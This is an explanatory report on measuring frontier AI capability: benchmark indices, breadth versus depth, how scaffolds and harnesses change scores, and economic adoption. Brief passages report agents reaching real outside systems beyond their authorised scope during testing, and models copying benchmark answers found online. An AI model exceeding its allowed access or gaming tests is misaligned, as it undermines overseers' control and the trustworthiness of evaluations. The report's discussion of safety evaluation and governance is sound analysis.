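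The second component was small and only borderline significant. Good results on tests of computer use and office work raised a model's score on it, while good results on video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics lowered it. A colleague who saw Burnham's weights said the component was simply Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based test. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but at least one did worse than predicted on the coding test.

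### The frontier from GPT-4 to 2026

Epoch AI's series of record-holders shows how far the scale has moved. These are some of them, up to August 2026:

| Release | Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | set by definition |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | set by definition |
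| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra (September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (November). GPT-4 held the lead for roughly a year, but according to Epoch AI, no model since has led for as long as four months.

Progress sped up in 2024. In September, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which were trained after pretraining to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Since then, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster.

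That figure deserves some caution. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The size of a step on the index also depends partly on the formula used to calculate it. *General capability*, an essay on ways of measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not represent the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. The index is much better evidence that Claude Fable 5 is far ahead of GPT-4 than that the pace of progress has almost exactly doubled.

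### Is the common factor real?

Test scores can rise together without any shared ability behind them. Suppose that training in tax law never helped a model with chess, or vice versa, but every company added more training data for both each year. A 2026 model would beat a 2023 model at both, and the two scores would be strongly correlated.

Burnham's "contingent" possibility is that developers work separately on each ability because customers want them all. The "deep" alternative is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark tables would look much the same in either case.

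The range of release dates accounts for part of the correlation. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, and METR's measurements run from a 2019 model to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The index is also much less informative about models released at the same time. In late 2025, the ten best models in the study by Ho and colleagues were within about 0.2 units of one another on its original scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they spanned only about four months of progress.

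The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and omits much economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without any change in the models. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* lists one study that found a single factor, one that found three, and Burnham's, which found two components. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changing sets of models and to collections of tests that are too narrow.

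Training data is harder to assess, because companies do not publish what they use. In experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues on smaller open models, practice in one field helped with some fields but not others, which supports a mixture of the two explanations. Burnham regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. An unusual benchmark that no company had trained for would be a good test, but outsiders can't tell what companies have trained for.

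Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. This would inflate those models' scores and make them seem closer to the frontier than they are. Training for benchmarks does not convincingly explain the whole common factor, because the factor also helps to predict METR's results.

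The objection is therefore strong against the idea of a single general intelligence inside the model, but much weaker against the claim that frontier models are broad. One network that does well on dozens of different benchmarks is a different kind of product from a chess engine, even if its developer had to work on each ability separately. Which explanation is right matters more for tasks that no developer has worked on. If the contingent view is right, a high index is little help in predicting how a model will do on them.

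### Breadth and depth

The index compares models with one another, so it cannot show how close any of them is to human ability. Two other schemes use people as the standard and treat breadth (the range of tasks a system can do) separately from depth (how well it does them).

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023. It is a grid with performance down the side and two columns, for narrow and general systems. Above a bottom level for software that isn't AI, there are five levels:

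| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | An unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

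Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is three levels above the first ChatGPT, but it is in the narrow column rather than the general one. Making it better at chess would never have changed its column. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which builds on the grid, adds that a general system should also be able to learn new skills.

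The grid is less clear about general systems than about specialists because it has no fixed list of tasks, so two people could put the same frontier model on different levels. A single level also hides differences within a model, which can be expert at programming and merely emerging at something else. Google DeepMind has since tried to supply the missing detail in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

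Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already produced scores. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as good as a well-educated adult at every mental ability that adult has. Their test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental testing and which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of these abilities, adapted human tests for each, and made each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 means general intelligence.

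| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the improvement came from mathematics, reasoning, reading and writing, and from sight and hearing, which the 2023 model lacked. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Unlike a person, a language model starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless other software supplies it.

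*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A model with full marks in nine areas and none for memory would reach 90%, although a person unable to form new memories could hardly hold a job. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. That seems too harsh, since it rates the two models as equal. The ten separate scores are more useful than either combined score.

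These results are more than a year old, and applying them to current models would be a mistake. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September 2026 that people may come to see GPT-6 Astra as the point at which AGI arrived. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a model needs full marks in all ten areas, including memory, to count as AGI.

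### Uneven ability

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and gaps "jagged". It is clearest where models and people find different tasks difficult. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale of ability can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

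Learning from experience has been another weak point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve through repeated attempts. It reported that they struggled to do so. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, depending on the software around it. AI systems may be improving at this, but the two tests are too different for the second result to refute the first.

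Ability is also uneven within a single field, and METR's time horizons show how much. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. In METR's 2025 estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

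The 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon had less than doubled. Opus 4.5 could finish some tasks that would take a skilled person most of an afternoon, but it still failed a fair number that would take half an hour. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to over twenty, so the exact ratio means little. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who relies on a model to work unsupervised, and they may want a stricter threshold.

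Even for the newest models, consistency has to be measured separately from average accuracy. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it always got the same questions right, or about 91%, if it was equally likely to get any question wrong. In the second case, the model would score very well on an ordinary benchmark, but a firm that ran it on the same question every weekday would get at least one wrong answer in more than a third of weeks.

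### Where specialists still win

General models have replaced many specialised ones, especially in language, but not in every area. Burnham recalls that early large language models quickly overtook the separate systems researchers had built for individual language tasks.

In 2026 the strongest chess players are still dedicated engines such as Stockfish, which examines millions of positions a second. A language model learns chess mainly from written games and commentary and works out its moves in text, which is a slow way to search. Predicting protein structure also relies on specialized systems. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on laboratory-measured structures to predict the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. A frontier model can explain what the result means, but a biologist who needs the structure will use AlphaFold or a similar program. The bank's default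 model probably belongs with these two examples.

These tasks all have a clear measure of success and a lot of data or simulated practice that is not ordinary text. The index is not a useful guide to the abilities of systems built for them. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and Stockfish, for example, could not process the questions in most of the benchmarks.

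A general model can also be configured for a specialty or use specialist software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra for Law, a version of the company's general model configured for lawyers, scores higher than the standard version on a benchmark of legal assignments. A frontier model that can run other programs doesn't need to play chess better than Stockfish, because it can start Stockfish and copy its moves.

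## What do tools and surrounding software add to a model?

A language model only produces text, so it cannot run the chess engine Stockfish by itself. It can write a request to analyse a position, but another program has to read the request, run Stockfish and return the move. This program is the scaffold, or harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes it as everything around the model: the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way their output gets back to the model, and the method for trimming a conversation that has grown too long. An agent is a model and scaffold that carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

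### The tool loop

The scaffold first sends the model a block of text containing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The model then either answers the user or writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If it writes a call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

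Suppose an analyst at the bank notices that a quarterly report lists loan losses of £4.2 million, while the accounts show £3.9 million. She gives an agent access to the report's folder and asks it to find and correct the mistake. The scaffold provides three tools, for searching files, running Python code and editing spreadsheet cells.

The model's first call might be `search_files(text="loan losses")`. The scaffold runs the search and returns the names of two workbooks, a summary and a list of losses by branch. The model then writes a few lines of Python to add up the branch losses. They come to £3.9 million, so the mistake is probably in the summary. A second piece of code prints the summary's formula, which adds up rows 2 to 41 of the branch list. Rows 2 to 40 are branches, but row 41 is a £0.3 million subtotal for one region, so the formula counts that region twice. The model calls the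 editing tool to change 41 to 40, runs the code again to check the new total, and writes the analyst a short explanation. This reply contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

Without tools, the model could have told the analyst what kinds of mistake to look for, but it could not have opened the files. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance. If the branch losses had come to £4.2 million, the model would have had to look for the mistake elsewhere.

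In a conventional system, a programmer decides beforehand what each output will do. The bank's default model produces a probability, and a line of code sends every application above the cut-off to a loan officer. A spam filter's output moves an email to the junk folder. These systems can make bad decisions, but their operators can list every action the systems can take. Operators can also list an agent's tools, but not everything the agent might do with them, because a tool that runs code can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow. In 2026, agents reached real outside systems during testing. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra* mentions that one such incident informed a new test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope.

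### Memory and sub-agents

Running the loop does not change the model's parameters, so anything the model has found out about the task must be in its context, the text it can read at once. Contexts have a maximum length, and long jobs exceed it. The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the scaffold drops the oldest text. Another is compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older text.

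A summary can leave out details that matter later, such as why an attempted fix failed. OpenAI has therefore added another method to Codex, its coding agent, in which the model keeps notes from one context to the next and can search the earlier text for anything the notes missed. A scaffold can also save notes between conversations. The bank's agent could record that row 41 is a subtotal and read this before starting the next quarter's report.

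A scaffold can let the model use another copy of itself as a tool. The main model writes an instruction, and the scaffold gives it to a copy with an otherwise empty context. This copy, or sub-agent, runs its own tool loop and sends back only its conclusion. If the analyst wanted the agent to check forty branch workbooks, the main model could assign them to forty sub-agents working at the same time. It would then read forty short answers instead of forty workbooks. But a sub-agent has only the information in its instruction and what its tools return, so a vague instruction can waste its work.

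### A shared way to connect tools

If ten AI applications use the same fifty tools, and every pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard that requires only one connection for each application and one for each tool, or 60 in all. *MCP Explained*, an educational guide, compares it to a USB-C port. According to Reactify Solutions' *Model Context Protocol in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, Anthropic introduced the standard in November 2024, the Linux Foundation now governs it, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also support it.

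In the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host is the application a person uses. Inside it, a client handles the connection to each server, a program that provides a particular tool or data source. In the July 2026 version, a client can send the request `server/discover` to get a description of a server's capabilities. Servers can offer three kinds of feature: tools for taking actions, resources for supplying data, and prompt templates. The host controls which connections the client may make and handles the user's consent.

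A company can therefore extend an agent without changing the model. If the bank's accounting supplier published an MCP server, the analyst's agent could look up the official loss figures itself, even if the model's developer had never heard of the supplier.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test of learning in unfamiliar environments, show how much the scaffold can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of simple video games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished.

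The score depends on both completing levels and using few actions. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than people. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions.

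When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model chooses to write, but not the private reasoning behind its moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction when the conversation grew long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

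| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

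Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness, and the better runs were also cheaper.

OpenAI had already found a likely cause in July, with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the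 output tokens.

Astra's gap shows that the model could already solve nearly all of the private games. OpenAI says that the two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, so they most likely let Astra keep and use what it had worked out. However, the 37 points are not a general estimate of how much a better harness helps. Sol gained 25 points from the same settings on a different set of games, and better memory would not help with a one-step task.

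With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports, including TNW's, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, so that gap does not measure progress between the models alone.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what Astra can do in practice, because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and runs them that way in its products. It also seems a fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move.

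A harness can also contain strategies that people worked out, and when it does, a high score is weaker evidence about the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one custom-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. This is why the foundation keeps harnesses made for its games off the official leaderboard.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models could do this engineering themselves. For each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, the model wrote three harnesses and revised each one twice after feedback from five practice games. On twenty held-out games, the harnesses' scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. The first versions averaged 24.5 points, and the revisions added only 2.8 points on average, which could be chance. Harnesses developed with guidance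 from engineers reached 100 on the public games with Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the models had plenty of room to improve. However, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reported clear benefits from automatic harness improvement on the same benchmark.

### Gains from tools and extra computation

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model took *C* operations to train, and an improvement makes it perform like a model that took *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

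One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these tests the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than a 9-fold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

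Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. The individual estimates are rough because they are based on figures from other people's papers rather than new experiments. A gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as good in every respect as one with 20 times the training compute, since a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation.

Tools still help much stronger models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. The Mythos run with tools also used compaction and allowed up to 3 million tokens, so tools may not account for the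 whole difference. A model with web search could also find the answers online, so the Mythos evaluators blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model check the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases of copying as wrong.

Inference compute, the computation a finished model uses while working, can raise scores on its own. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They averaged these gains across the models:

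| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

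The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the budgets were already large, but HealthBench started with a small budget and still showed almost no gain.

These scores count the best of a model's attempts, and in half the runs the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user with a new question usually has no such feedback, but a programmer whose code has good tests does, and so does an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked.

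*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that all of them kept improving, but with diminishing returns. After a certain point, starting separate attempts was more efficient than extending the current one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On its hardest test, a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to only one more solved problem, which could have been luck. The paper concludes that extra computation helps an agent carry out its strategy but does little to help it find a better one.

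### How much the choice of scaffold matters

Comparisons between coding scaffolds seem to give contradictory results. Many use SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real faults in open-source software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scores, among models that appeared on the benchmark's leaderboard with more than one scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

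Liu and Han suspected that some of these differences were due to chance, because an agent that attempts the same tasks twice rarely gets exactly the same score. They ran seven models in three current scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, as did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. The one model they tested on spreadsheet editing scored between 87.0% and 88.8% in all three scaffolds.

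They did find some larger effects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 of the 45 tasks in a scaffold called OpenCode, but only 20 or 21 in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. With another model, on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind. Token use can differ more than scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

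These results would make sense if most of the gain comes from having any scaffold that works properly. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, yet on average it does about as well as Claude Code. A model with no tools could not open the software or run its tests. A badly connected scaffold is not much better. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

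Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

### Testing the model or the system

A model's capability is therefore not fixed, unlike its number of parameters. A company could test a bare model, find that it cannot carry out a cyberattack, and release it. A customer might then add tools, memory and a larger token budget, and produce a system that can carry one out. Davidson and colleagues regarded this as a problem for governance, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model but many can afford to improve one. They proposed a safety buffer, which means taking precautions while a model's test results are still some way below the dangerous level.

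*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running a model in several scaffolds to judge the model itself. A tester who wants to judge a product can instead test the model and its scaffold together. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers should report results over a range of token budgets, since a test at a single budget may not show what the model would do with more tokens.

A scaffold can add only so much, because it helps only a model that is already able to use it. The analyst's agent needs a model that can write working code and recognise a subtotal. Davidson and colleagues noted that many of the techniques they surveyed worked only once models were large enough. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hardest repairs, changing the model made far more difference than changing the scaffold. The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 10 to 15, depending on which of the three scaffolds it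 used, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38.

McFadyen and colleagues saw the same limit when they gave models up to 100 million tokens to carry out a simulated cyberattack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed a large share of those steps before levelling off.

This is a good reason not to expect even a well-designed scaffold to turn just any model into a frontier system. It is much less reassuring about frontier models, because they are the most able to use what a scaffold provides. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving.

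Developers also build successful scaffolding techniques into later models through post-training. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added to models from outside and OpenAI later built into o1. Scaffolding written for older models can then hinder newer ones. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 is better at checking its own work and at delegating to sub-agents without being told to. The company advises developers to delete the checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 check too much.

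## How does frontier AI enter the economy, and how did earlier AI?

Conventional AI was part of everyday business long before ChatGPT. American lenders have used FICO's general credit score since 1989, and card issuers began using neural networks to flag suspicious payments in the early 1990s. Advertising platforms use models to predict who will click on an advert, and logistics companies use them to forecast demand. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly half of the organisations in McKinsey's survey used AI between 2018 and 2022. The share is now 89%, although McKinsey has changed its definition of use several times.

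Frontier AI and earlier AI are both used heavily in the economy, but they differ in how a firm gets them and how many other firms rely on the same model.

### One model behind many products

A firm used to buy or build a separate system for each task. The bank from earlier sections would have trained its own model to predict loan defaults, bought fraud detection from a specialist vendor, and paid another company for software to sort its post.

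A frontier developer instead sells access to one model through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send the model requests and receive its replies. The bank's letter search, spreadsheet agent and coding tool could all use the same model, and so could a rival bank, a hospital and a tutoring company.

Many small firms use AI without building a connection to it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had been through the bank's training programme. Of those using AI, 86% used standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, 54% used AI features in software they already had, and only 12% had custom-built tools. When a supplier adds AI to an accounting program, a firm can start using a frontier model without anyone there choosing one.

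Thousands of lenders already relied on a shared supplier, FICO, before frontier AI. A fault in a credit score affects lending, but a fault in a widely used frontier model can affect lending, medical notes and software at the same time.

### Who controls and knows what

Suppose the bank wants an assistant to answer customers who have fallen behind on their loans. It buys one from a software company, which built it on a frontier model that runs in a cloud provider's data centres. Five parties now have a hand in each reply:

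| Party | Controls | Knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, price, and when to withdraw a version | The training data and its own test results | The bank's procedures, or what a mistake costs there |
| Cloud provider | Chips, data centres and access to them | How much computing its customers use | Whether the replies are right |
| Application maker | Instructions, tools and choice of model | How the product does on its own tests | What the model learned from |
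| Deploying firm (the bank) | Where to use the assistant, and when staff step in | Its customers and its rules | How the model works, and sometimes which version it is |
| User (the customer) | What to ask, and whether to act on the reply | Their own circumstances | Often, which model wrote the reply |

Suppose a customer writes that her employer has cut her hours to zero, and the assistant classifies her as employed and sends a demand for payment. The bank may see the mistake when she complains. The application maker can add an instruction about zero hours, but only the developer can retrain the model, and it may never hear of the case. With the default model, the same few analysts chose the data, trained the model and tested it, so they could trace a mistake through every step.

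In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The regulators attributed this largely to firms using models from outside suppliers.

Some companies fill several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, runs a cloud business and sells office software that uses Gemini. The bank could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. It would then decide when to change versions, and the developer could not withdraw the model or see how the bank used it.

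Control over access also matters commercially. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off much of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes a coding tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Many Windsurf customers had to use Claude another way or switch models.

### The theory of general-purpose technologies

*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, sets out a theory of inventions that spread through many industries, such as steam power, the electric motor and the semiconductor. These technologies keep improving and prompt complementary innovation, meaning that they make further invention more worthwhile in the industries that use them. A better semiconductor encourages someone to design a better hearing aid, and demand for hearing aids gives the chip maker a reason to improve the semiconductor.

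The chip maker receives only part of the value of a better hearing aid, and the hearing-aid firm receives only part of the value of a better chip. The theory therefore also predicts that both will tend to invest less than would be best for the two together, and that each may wait for the other to invest first.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues applied the idea of a general-purpose technology to language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human reviewers and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task in a US government database of occupations, without lowering quality. They estimated that a model alone could do this for about 15% of all tasks, and a model with software built on top of it could do so for between 47% and 56%.

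These figures measure exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could speed up. They do not forecast how much firms will use it or how many jobs will be lost. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI. The gap between the two estimates is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that most of the potential depends on complementary products.

Conventional machine learning is arguably a general-purpose technology too, since banks, advertisers and hospitals all use it. But its general-purpose part is the method, which anyone can learn and use to train a model for one job. With frontier AI, the trained model itself is general-purpose, and a handful of companies own the leading models. If frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, it is one sold as a product, with suppliers, prices and outages.

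### How widely firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until autumn 2025, it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". According to EIG, an American policy group, the share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%.

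Most of that jump must come from the wording. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The survey also stopped during the federal shutdown, which the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* dates from 1 October to 13 November. The two series therefore don't overlap, and joining them on one chart would falsely suggest a boom.

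The rise has been steady under the new wording. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to that date and found 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, and between 21% and 24% in each size group below 50 employees.

The newest figures are harder to interpret because the question's wording has changed again. Since 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", noting that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering yes fell to 24.2% and "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused these changes.

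None of the three questions separates frontier AI from conventional AI. The 2025 wording listed machine learning and voice recognition among its examples, so the bank could have answered yes because of its default model alone. A Census supplement gives a better idea of what firms are doing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 117,000 responses to it, a response rate of around 10%. Among firms with AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT. Most of these firms (57%) used AI in no more than three functions. When workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing (85%).

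Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things. The Census gives a two-person shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by the number of people they employ, its estimate for the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18% to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares a similar Census figure with a survey in which 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and many of them may use it without their employer counting it.

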